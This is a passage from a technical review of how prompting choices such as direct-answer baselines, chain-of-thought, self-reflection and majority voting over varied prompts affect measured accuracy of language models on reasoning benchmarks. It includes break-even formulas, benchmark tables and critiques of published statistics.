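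The correction failed on HotpotQA, leaving 88 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 84 without it. Many correct answers there are long names, so length doesn't indicate reasoning, and only 20% of answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. A 64-token cutoff didn't solve the problem, because it missed 87% of the answers that contained reasoning. Chain-of-thought also made little difference, scoring on average 0.9 points above requested answers but 1.3 points below forced ones. Multiplying by 1 − *w* can shrink that loss but can't turn it into a gain.

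Beginning a model's answer for it can change more than whether it reasons, so forced answers don't perfectly isolate what written reasoning contributes. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave long requested answers to only 4% of MATH-500 questions, so the formula predicts almost no difference between its requested and forced scores, but it scored 36.2% with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones. Forced answers are still the better baseline for estimating the contribution of written reasoning. Requested answers are the right comparison for deciding whether to add a chain-of-thought instruction to a product that would otherwise request a short answer.

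### Why five-shot prompting seemed to help and hurt

The choice of baseline can reverse the measured effect of another prompting method. In Ariel and colleagues' version of five-shot prompting, the model saw five questions with their answers, but no working, before the real question. On GSM8K, this lowered the average accuracy of requested answers by 5.7 points but raised that of forced answers by 2.9 points.

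The likely reason is that the examples led the models to answer briefly. The share of requested answers that were long fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, so many models lost the benefit of written reasoning. Forced answers already left almost no room for reasoning, so the examples could affect their accuracy only in other ways. An evaluator who looked only at requested answers might conclude that examples make models worse at arithmetic, when the examples mainly stopped the models from writing out their reasoning.

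### Format failures that look like reasoning failures

Accuracy also depends on how the scoring program finds the answer. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, such as a number in a box. Lenient scoring also accepts a correct answer elsewhere in the response or in a slightly different form. Ariel and colleagues used both, calling the lenient version "content scoring". Human raters examined 215 answers that only lenient scoring had accepted and agreed that 98.1% were correct.

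Strict scoring can make a small gain from chain-of-thought look large. When asked for only the final answer on HotpotQA, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, another of the larger models, usually left out the box. Its accuracy rose from 18.8% with requested answers to 61.6% with chain-of-thought under strict scoring, but only from 61.3% to 64.2% under lenient scoring. Almost all of the apparent 42.8-point gain therefore came from formatting. Similarly, five-shot prompting on BIG-Bench Hard raised the accuracy of requested answers by 21.7 points under strict scoring but only 1.4 under lenient scoring. The examples helped mostly by teaching the models the format.

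Reasoning can also appear to hurt accuracy when it makes answers harder to extract. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) describes an open competition on linguistics problems in which 33 teams tried chain-of-thought, which lowered their scores on average, partly for this reason. In separate tests of leading models on the same kind of problems, better answer extraction alone raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

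A format failure is easiest to recognize when a score is implausibly low. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found that 96% to 98% of Phi-4-Reasoning's GSM8K responses contained no answer that their program could extract. They attributed the model's very low score to its failure to give a usable final answer rather than simply to poor mathematics. The limit of 512 tokens per response probably contributed, since the model's training encourages long reasoning.

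Less extreme failures are harder to notice. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, classified an error as a reasoning failure if a model got a question wrong both with and without the relevant rule in the prompt. When the benchmark replaced the free-text answers to some questions with a fixed list of options, the number of reasoning failures fell from 168 to 77. Some models had probably known the right answer but worded it differently, though the list may also have made the questions easier.

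Lenient scoring isn't always more accurate. Verma scored the same Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K with three extraction rules and got 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. The lowest score came from a loose rule that searched for equals signs and phrases such as "answer is", and often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. Such a rule penalizes written working, so it would make chain-of-thought look less accurate than it is.

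### Reading published claims about who benefits

Ariel and colleagues found that 16 of 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer baseline did nothing to prevent the model from reasoning in that baseline. They asked for the final answer, showed examples with answers only, or gave the question without any instruction. Some of these baselines are more reliable than others. Wei and colleagues used answer-only examples for their baseline in 2022, and such examples nearly eliminated long answers in the GSM8K test described above. A question with no instruction is much weaker protection against reasoning.

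When chain-of-thought helps, the measured gain will be too small if the model already reasons in its baseline answers. A large gain is therefore safer evidence than a small one. Hebenstreit et al. used the question alone as their baseline and concluded that GPT-4 benefited the most from reasoning prompts. If GPT-4 also reasoned in its baseline answers, its true gain was even larger. But a model that shows no gain may not benefit from reasoning, or it may already have been reasoning in the baseline. This ambiguity affects the 2025 report by Meincke and colleagues that chain-of-thought helps mainly older or smaller models, because the report relies on asking models for direct answers.

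The choice of baseline also affects whether chain-of-thought appears to help larger models more. Ariel and colleagues looked at eight series of models, each from one developer and in several sizes. On MATH-500, gains from chain-of-thought grew with model size in seven of the eight series when the baseline was requested answers, but in only four when it was forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, gains grew with size in six series with requested answers and in all eight with forced answers.

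Requesting direct answers instead of forcing them hid much of the extra gain that stronger models got from chain-of-thought. On MATH-500, a model with 10 points higher direct accuracy gained about 0.3 points more from chain-of-thought when direct accuracy and the gain were both measured with requested answers, and about 10.7 points more when both were measured with forced answers.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, concluded that chain-of-thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, a well-known claim that holds with either baseline. Across 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, the average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without. In their own tests of 14 models, they asked for an immediate answer and checked that, on average, it came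 early in the response.

Reasoning in the baseline probably makes the evidence for this conclusion look weaker than it is. Models told to answer directly reason most often on open-ended mathematics questions, so the measured gain should be too small especially there. Ariel and colleagues confirmed the pattern on BIG-Bench Hard, where symbolic tasks gained 14.5 points more than language tasks when the baseline requested a direct answer, and 18.2 points more when it forced one.

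## When does asking a model to reflect and verify raise accuracy?

When a model checks its answers, it can correct mistakes but also replace right answers with wrong ones. Asking a model to reflect and verify therefore raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new errors. That depends on how well the model checks and how many of its answers were right to begin with.

### The break-even point

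Suppose that a share *p* of a model's first answers is right. Checking repairs a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *d* of the right ones. Accuracy after checking is then

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

Checking helps only if the repairs, (1 − p)c, exceed the losses, pd. In other words,

c > d × p / (1 − p)

For reflection to raise accuracy, *c* must exceed 4*d* if 80% of first answers are right, but only about 0.67*d* if 40% are right. A model that repairs 30% of its wrong answers (*c* = 0.3) and spoils 10% of its right ones (*d* = 0.1) would fall from 80% to 78% accuracy on an easy set of questions but rise from 40% to 54% on a hard set. The same instruction can therefore help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, even if the model checks equally well on both.

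The requirement becomes very strict at high accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that at 95% accuracy, the share of wrong answers that checking fixes (*c*) must be more than 19 times the share of right answers it spoils (*d*). If checking spoils more than about 5% of right answers, accuracy falls even if every wrong answer is fixed.

The change in accuracy can also be written as

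(c + d) × (c / (c + d) − p)

so checking moves accuracy toward c / (c + d), which is 75% in the example above. A model that starts below this value gains, and one that starts above it loses. If *c* and *d* stay constant, repeated rounds of checking lead to the same accuracy from any starting point. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) reports this convergence in experiments that varied the initial accuracy.

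The formula fits best when a model answers first and reviews its answer in a second response. The reflection prompt in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization*, which had no consistent effect on accuracy, asks for both the answer and the review in one response. Such a prompt can also change the model's first attempt. If the model already checks its work by default, the formula should count only the repairs and losses that the prompt adds.

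### Measured repairs and losses

Two studies from 2026 compared individual answers before and after the model reviewed them without outside information. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five recent models, some of them proprietary. The first two rows below come from Zhang's counts, and the other three come from the shares that Stav and colleagues published.

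| Model and task | First answers right (*p*) | Wrong answers repaired (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*d*) | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level multiple choice) | 13.5% | 17.3% | 63.0% | 22% | +6.5 |
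| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple-choice reasoning tasks) | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 34% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT (finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula) | 75.6% | 73.7% | 0% | 100% | +17.9 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller model changed its right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, but it started with so few right answers that its accuracy still rose 25.5 points, while the larger model's fell 1.1 points.

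The smaller model's gain probably overstates the value of checking, because first answers on GSM8K were unusually poor in Zhang's tests. Only 21.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, while *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports 90.1% accuracy for a single response from the same model. If the first responses contained little written working, the review may have helped mainly by giving the models a second chance to reason.

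Across all the models Zhang tested, reviewing lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Reviewing can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 50.0% before one round of review and 50.1% after, and on one set of questions the model kept its answer 95% of the time.

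### Does checking help more on harder questions?

The formula is an identity, so it always matches the measured changes. It predicts larger gains on harder questions only if *c* and *d* stay roughly the same as questions get harder, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

An early test supported the prediction. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) gave GPT-3.5 ten candidate answers to each HotpotQA question, including some deliberately poor ones, and asked it to reflect on them before answering. Reflection stopped helping once the share of right candidates reached about 20% on questions that people had rated easy, about 30% on medium questions and about 50% on hard ones. Reflection therefore helped most when few candidates were right, but the difficulty of the question also mattered.

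Longer reasoning shows a similar pattern. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) added the word "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped reasoning early. On MATH-500, once reasoning reached about 2,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 8,000 on the hardest, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The experiment tested the length of reasoning rather than an instruction to reflect, and some of the paper's figures conflict. On the AIME, it reports that more answers became wrong than became right between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but also that accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9%.

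Some evidence also suggests that more accurate models repair a smaller share of their errors, because the errors they still make are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked three older models to review their wrong answers to difficult GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which had initially solved 66% and 70% of the problems, repaired 27% and 29% of their errors. DeepSeek-Chat, which had solved 94%, repaired only 17%. At that rate, checking would raise DeepSeek's accuracy only if it changed fewer than about 1.1% of right answers to wrong ones. But DeepSeek made just 30 errors, so its lower repair rate could be due to chance.

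Problems of intermediate difficulty may benefit most, because the model can solve them but doesn't do so reliably. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used a program to point out algebra errors while a model was writing. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems the model had solved in one to three of four ordinary attempts. They measured the gain against a fifth attempt that they hadn't used to sort the problems. Otherwise, problems the model had failed by bad luck would have seemed to improve even if the feedback did nothing.

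### Reflection that models do without being asked

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much reasoning models gain from reflection within a single response. They collected 3,427 responses to five mathematics benchmarks from each of eight models, which ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, identified every line in each reasoning trace that gave a possible final answer. A program then marked these candidate answers right or wrong. The researchers counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

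Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous candidate. Usually, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. This figure is a share of all reflections, including the many that followed a right answer, so it isn't the repair rate *c*. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points from the first candidate to the final answer, depending on the model. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens.

The gains are small enough that errors in extracting candidate answers could matter. Human raters rejected about 6% of a sample of extracted candidates, and extracting the wrong first candidate could make later reflection look more useful than it was. However, Kang and colleagues got a similar result from a more direct test, in which stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9% and made responses 30% shorter.

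Reflection didn't always help more on harder benchmarks. Averaged over the eight models, it added about 6 points on Olympiad Bench and 3.8 on MATH-500, the easiest benchmark, but only 0.6 on AIME 2024. Stopping Qwen3-8B early, however, lowered its accuracy more on AIME 2024 (4.2 points) than on MATH-500 (3.0 points). Most of the models also produced more candidate answers on MATH-500 than on the AIME, so they seem to do more checking on easier problems, which need it less.

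These results are only indirect evidence about the effect of asking a model to reflect, because these models reflected without being asked. An instruction might prompt a more useful kind of check. If it only prompts more checks of the same kind, most of them will confirm the answer the model already had, so accuracy will change little.

### Early failures and the wording of the prompt

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly at first, but only 183 after reviewing its answers once. Reitich's reanalysis shows that GPT-4 had little room to improve, since only nine of its original answers were wrong. It must also have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones.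 When Huang and colleagues used the answer key to limit revisions to wrong answers, GPT-4's score rose to 195.

Part of the damage in early studies came from wording that led models to report mistakes. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction*, tested Llama-3 8B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. Its initial accuracy was 64.4%. They then compared two ways of asking for a review:

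| Prompt | Right answers judged wrong | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the problem with the response below?" | 18.9% | 57.8% |
| "Verify that the response below is correct." | 7.6% | 63.5% |

A prompt to find mistakes implies that the response contains some. On GSM8K, such a prompt lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 64.3%, while a prompt to verify the response left it almost unchanged at 82.6%. But when asked to verify, the model missed 95% of the wrong answers, so the check brought little benefit.

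The wording of a review prompt still affects newer models' accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions and compared five review prompts. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt, which told models to keep their answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, lowered it least. Prompts that pushed models to switch answers caused more additional errors than corrections. Zhang gives no error bars for this comparison, and yes/no questions may be a special case, because changing a right answer always makes it wrong.

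Later work has shown that the 2023 conclusion was too broad. Silver, Sun and colleagues planted errors in models' reasoning and found that many models corrected them, including some without special training for long reasoning (*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, 2025). In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often missed errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3% on average, which suggests that the models could fix the errors but didn't start checking for them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained to check their own solutions became much better at finding and correcting errors.

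Prompted review alone can also raise the accuracy of recent models. Stav and colleagues found significant gains on every benchmark when they pooled the results from their five models, although individual models sometimes did worse.

### When an imperfect checker still helps

A checker can make many mistakes and still be useful if the model can try again. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analysed a model that labels each of its reasoning steps right or wrong and replaces any step that it labels wrong with a new attempt. They proved that, with unlimited retries, checking raises accuracy whenever the share of right steps that the model rejects and the share of wrong steps that it accepts add up to less than 100%. Random guessing gives a total of exactly 100%, so any checker that does better than guessing will help.

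For example, suppose 80 of 100 attempted steps are right. The checker rejects 30% of the right steps and accepts half of the wrong ones, so 56 right steps and 10 wrong ones pass. About 85% of the accepted steps are now right. The improvement compounds over a chain of steps. Ten steps would all be right about 11% of the time without checking and about 19% of the time with it.

This is consistent with the break-even formula, because the effect of a false alarm depends on what the model does next. Suppose the same checker reviews 100 complete answers, of which 80 are right, and rejects 24 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If the model replaces each rejected answer with a fresh attempt that is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises to about 83%. But a model may avoid repeating an answer it has rejected. If it always did so, it would replace all 24 rejected right answers with wrong ones,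 and accuracy would fall to 66% even if it corrected all 10 wrong ones. In a review prompt, asking the model to solve the problem again may therefore work better than asking for a different answer.

Yu and colleagues tested their method on multiplication and Sudoku, using models with only 1 to 16 million parameters. The theorem also assumes that the checker's error rates stay constant, which may not be true in practice. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models became worse over repeated rounds at recognizing the right answers still under review. One likely reason is that a right answer stays under review only if the model keeps rejecting it, so the right answers left in later rounds are the ones it finds hardest to recognize.

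### Memory, calculation and outside feedback

How well a model can check an answer depends on what it can check the answer against. If a question depends on recalling a fact, the model can only check its answer against the same memory that produced it. On Humanity's Last Exam, which mixes expert knowledge with reasoning, DeepSeek V3.1's second answers look more like new guesses than corrections. They were right 17% of the time when the first answer was wrong, and only 37% of the time when the first answer was right.

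Calculation can provide a more independent check. A model can substitute a solution into an equation, or test whether proposed values satisfy every part of a logical formula, without repeating the work that produced the answer. In Stav and colleagues' tests, review changed at most 2.1% of all SAT answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam. Across BBEH subtasks, models tended to gain more from review when answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65). This correlation is only a rough guide because it relies on two other models' ratings of how easy the answers were to verify.

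Checking an answer by calculation can't catch every error. If a model misreads a problem and sets up the wrong equation, its solution may still satisfy that equation. Repeating the original calculation is an even weaker check, because the model can easily make the same mistake twice.

Outside feedback adds information that the model didn't produce. In an experiment by Elimelech and colleagues, a computer algebra system tested equations as the model wrote them. When an equation failed, the program inserted a short message that began with "Wait", marked the line as wrong and gave the values of both sides. The program had no access to the final answer. On 2,700 algebra and calculus problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. Nearly all the improvement came in responses where the program found an error. The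 comparison was with uninterrupted responses, so some of the improvement may have come from the word "Wait" rather than the calculation.

Feedback based on an answer key or another judgment of correctness changes the test even more. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions and then told them which questions had failed. The pass rate rose from 23% to 44% after the models reflected and tried again. But the models never retried questions that had passed, so *d* was zero and even random retries could only raise the score. About 85% of the failed retries repeated the same kind of fault. A score obtained this way isn't comparable with one from an ordinary reflection prompt, which leaves the model to decide which answers need correcting.

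## When does asking for several solutions raise accuracy?

A model that produces several solutions to a question is more likely to get at least one right. Accuracy rises only if the model or an external rule then selects a correct one. Three procedures select the answer in different ways.

### Three procedures and what they cost

| Procedure | What makes the solutions differ | What picks the final answer | Output tokens for eight solutions |
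|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-solution exploration | The model looks for different approaches within one response | The model | About eight times one solution, plus the comparison |
| Majority voting with one prompt | Chance in sampling | A count of the final answers | About eight times one response |
| Majority voting with several strategy prompts | Chance and the different instructions | A count of the final answers | The total for eight responses, whose lengths vary by strategy |

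A model that tries several approaches in one response can compare them and look for the mistake when two disagree, so it can reach the right answer even when most of its attempts are wrong. But the attempts aren't independent. If the model misreads the question at the start, the error will probably affect every approach. All the approaches must also fit within the length limit for one response. In voting, each attempt starts from scratch with its own length limit, and the attempts can run at the same time, but the count doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning behind each answer.

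The exploration prompt in *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* gave no reliable gain. One possible reason is that models find few distinct approaches. Yang and colleagues collected 217 distinct strategies from human solutions to their 80 competition problems. When they asked models for multiple strategies, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 184 distinct valid ones, DeepSeek-V3.2 152, GPT-5.4 151 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 110, or 1.4 per problem. Claude also lost the most accuracy under this prompt. Its score on the 16 geometry problems fell from 16 to 12.

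### What eight votes are worth

Votes from the same model are less informative than votes from independent judges, because the model tends to fail on the same questions each time. To measure this, score each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of *N* independent scores has 1/*N* of the variance of a single score. If every pair of attempts has correlation *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance is therefore

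effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For eight attempts and a correlation of 0.3, this is

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) = 8 / 3.1 ≈ 2.6

Even an unlimited number of attempts would be worth no more than 1/*r*, or 3.3 votes. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 would make the same eight attempts worth 4.7 votes. This is the reason to expect mixing strategies to help, since prompts that lead a model through different approaches might fail on different questions.

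The correlation *r* describes a whole set of questions. Repeated samples from one prompt are independent on any given question, and they are correlated across a benchmark only because some questions are harder than others. If a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, *r* is 1 and voting over eight attempts is no more accurate than one attempt. If the model has the same 70% chance on every question, *r* is 0 and voting helps a great deal.

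Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, measured a correlation of about 0.59 between votes for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. At that correlation, eight votes were worth only 1.55 independent votes, and 32 were worth 1.67. Single responses were right 79.2% of the time on average. Voting reached 81.6% with six responses and 81.9% with 32, while a calculation that assumed independent votes predicted almost 100%. One response used 323 tokens on average, eight used 2,592 and 32 used 10,327, so the last 26 responses used most of the tokens but added only 0.3 percentage points. The voting results slightly understate the accuracy of ordinary majority voting, because Yu and colleagues counted a question as correct only if more than half of the responses were right, with half credit for a tie. In ordinary majority voting, the right answer only needs to be the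 most common.

*Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time*, from March 2026, compares voting with two other methods on questions from Open-Platypus, a public collection that covers science, mathematics and coding.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting over six samples | 56.2% | 64.9% |
| Agreement between two models | 48.7% | 47.4% |
| Self-reflection | 47.2% | 50.6% |

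Voting shows the largest gain, but *Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) is weak evidence for ranking the methods. It doesn't name the models or give the number of questions, and the three baselines differ by up to nine points. A language model, rather than a fixed rule, judged whether answers were correct. The 47.4% for two models is the share of questions on which a verifier accepted their agreement, rather than their accuracy, and the paper doesn't report how many of the accepted answers were right.

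### Why the best prompt can change with the number of samples

The prompt that is most accurate with a single response may not be the most accurate when the answer is chosen by a vote over several responses. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, used probability theory to explain why. They call a question easy for a given prompt if the right answer is the single most likely one, and hard if some wrong answer is more likely. As the number of responses grows, the accuracy of voting approaches 100% on easy questions and zero on hard ones. With many responses, the best prompt is therefore the one that makes the most questions easy, even if another prompt is more accurate with a single response.

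The distribution of wrong answers also matters when the question is easy under both prompts. Liu and colleagues give an example from GSM8K that compares chain-of-thought prompting with step-back prompting, which asks the model to state the relevant principles before solving the problem. The first three columns of figures give the probability of each possible answer, and the others give the accuracy of voting, all in percent.

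| Prompt | Right answer | Wrong answer A | Wrong answer B | 1 sample | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-back | 64 | 35 | 1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 75.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60.0 | 69.6 | 76.9 |

With one sample, step-back prompting is four points more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting, but it is less accurate when the answer is chosen by a vote over five samples. Nearly all of its errors are the same wrong answer, which can often win the vote. Chain-of-thought errors are split between two wrong answers, so neither is likely to outvote the correct one.

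Liu and colleagues tested eight strategies on six models and six benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, chain-of-thought prompting was often not the best strategy with few samples, but it was the best on every model once there were enough samples. About 80% of the results for individual models and benchmarks fitted this trend. One exception was Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, where breaking the problem into smaller questions was best for one sample, chain-of-thought for 3 to 10 samples, and step-back prompting for 20 or more.

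In one of the eight strategies, which resembled multi-solution exploration, the model produced several solutions and then chose the most promising. Voting among chain-of-thought responses overtook this strategy, though Liu and colleagues didn't test the multi-solution strategy with the largest numbers of samples. The differences between strategies were often small. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated accuracy with unlimited samples was 88.2% for chain-of-thought and 86.4% for a question with no instruction. All six models date from 2024, so these effects may differ in size for newer models, but the mathematics still applies.

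Hard questions can make up most of a benchmark. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. A comparison of prompts on a test like this can therefore give different results for single responses and for votes, so reports should always state the number of samples.

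### Does it help to give each vote a different strategy?

Varying the prompt helps more when one correct answer among many samples is enough than when the final answer is chosen by majority vote. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 solutions to each problem in MBPP, a set of programming tasks. Varying the problem-solving instructions raised pass@100, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the 100, from 82.1% to 89.9%. On mathematics problems where the answer was chosen by majority vote, varied prompts gave no consistent improvement. A prompt that produces the right answer once in twenty attempts can raise pass@k, but it also adds nineteen wrong answers to the vote.

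Using different prompts makes errors less correlated. Yu and colleagues used a different template for each of eight votes, such as one asking for an algebraic approach or one asking for an estimate. They compared this with eight votes from a single prompt, testing five models on 12 benchmarks. Correlation fell in 55 of the 60 model-benchmark pairs, by an average of 16% across all 60. Accuracy changed only slightly, and in some cases it fell.

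The formula for effective votes helps explain this result. If the GSM8K correlation of 0.59 fell by 16%, eight votes would go from about 1.55 effective votes to only 1.8. Some templates were also less accurate than others, which can cancel the benefit. Giving more accurate templates more weight raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points in the seven combinations where the templates' accuracy varied most, and by 1.1 points in the rest. However, Yu and colleagues calculated the weights from the same answers they used to measure the gain, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

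Using several different prompts worked better than repeating one in a test of checking proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares 12 checking prompts used separately, one prompt that merges all 12, and the best single prompt repeated 12 times. The 12 separate prompts had the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on valid proofs and on invalid ones. The merged prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. The repeated prompt did worse than the 12 separate prompts even though the researchers chose its voting threshold after seeing the results, which should have favoured it.

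This doesn't contradict the results on solving problems. Each checking prompt targeted a different kind of flaw, and one real flaw is enough to reject a proof. When a model solves a problem, however, a right answer found with one strategy still has to win the vote. The merged prompt's poor result suggests that listing many strategies in one instruction isn't equivalent to running them separately.

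### The AIMO 3 experiments

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested mixed strategies on the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3), a competition with 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b made up to eight attempts at each problem and could run Python code in each one. The system chose an answer by a vote that gave somewhat more weight to confident attempts, and it stopped early if four attempts agreed. The original prompt already asked for step-by-step work with exploration, planning and verification, so it isn't a default prompt in the sense used here.

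The alternative prompts instructed the model to start with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem and apply a standard technique. Nitarach also tried a prompt that put code first.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original only | 39.3 on average over 21 runs |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
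| Two of each | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Work backwards only | 39 |
| Classify only | 36 |
| Code-first only | 41, 38 and 34 in three runs |

The data are too noisy to support Nitarach's conclusion that every change to the prompt failed and that more diversity made performance worse. Scores in the 21 baseline runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, so one new run would have to differ from the baseline by about 3.5 problems to pass the usual two-standard-error test. None of the mixtures differed by nearly that much, and one run couldn't have detected an effect of two problems.

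Together, the three mixtures averaged 39.3, the same as the baseline. That comparison is uncertain by about two problems either way, so mixing may have helped slightly, hurt slightly or done nothing. Code-first scored 41 on its first run, the best result of any alternative, but averaged only 37.7 over three runs, so a single run can be misleading.

The comparison between models is more convincing. With eight attempts per problem, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 over three runs, 8.3 fewer than gpt-oss-120b. That difference is much larger than any plausible effect of mixing the prompts Nitarach tested, though other prompts could have larger effects.

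### Why the AIMO 3 correlations are uninformative

Nitarach's explanation for the lack of improvement is that sampling at a high temperature had already made the errors uncorrelated, leaving nothing for different prompts to do. The evidence is a set of correlation estimates, each calculated from the votes on a single problem. If *v* of *N* attempts are right and *p* = *v*/*N*, the estimate is

r = [v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

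The first term is the share of pairs in which both attempts are right. Replacing *v* with *Np* turns the numerator into

p(Np − 1) / (N − 1) − p² = −p(1 − p) / (N − 1)

Dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) then gives

r = −1 / (N − 1)

The number of right answers cancels out, so the estimate depends only on the number of attempts. All the values that Nitarach reports fit this formula, including −0.500 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen. We therefore can't tell from them whether the errors were correlated.

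The formula is flawed because it uses the same votes twice, once to count pairs and once to estimate how often the model should be right. A valid estimate compares the pairs with the model's average accuracy over many problems, as Yu and colleagues did on GSM8K. Nitarach's figures for accuracy per attempt can't settle the question either. The figure for gpt-oss-120b is 0.69, the accuracy at which eight independent votes would produce a correct majority on 39.4 of 50 problems. The figures for gpt-oss-20b match its scores in the same way, so Nitarach probably calculated these figures from the scores by assuming the votes were independent.

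Nitarach also took the negative estimates as a sign that wrong answers scatter across many values. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, directly measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. For Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, they matched 14% of the time with the reasoning mode off and 26% with it on. Turning the mode on raised the rate in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. Althoubi didn't test gpt-oss-120b, but these results make it risky to assume that a reasoning model's errors scatter.

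### Right answers that lose the vote

Nitarach uses the term "selection loss" for cases where a right answer appears among the candidates but the procedure returns a wrong one. The competition's hosts estimated that gpt-oss-120b would find a right answer to about 45.5 of the 50 private problems in 20 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 43 to 48. The best voting run scored 42, which is 3.5 points below that estimate, though Nitarach gives the gap as six points. Six fits the gap between the estimate and the average score of 39.3, which is the fairer comparison because 42 was the luckiest of 21 runs.

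Even the six-point gap probably overstates the accuracy lost by choosing a wrong answer over a right one. The hosts' estimate allows 20 attempts, while Nitarach's system made at most eight. On some problems that the model can solve once in 20 attempts, all eight attempts would have been wrong, so no selection method could have produced a right answer.

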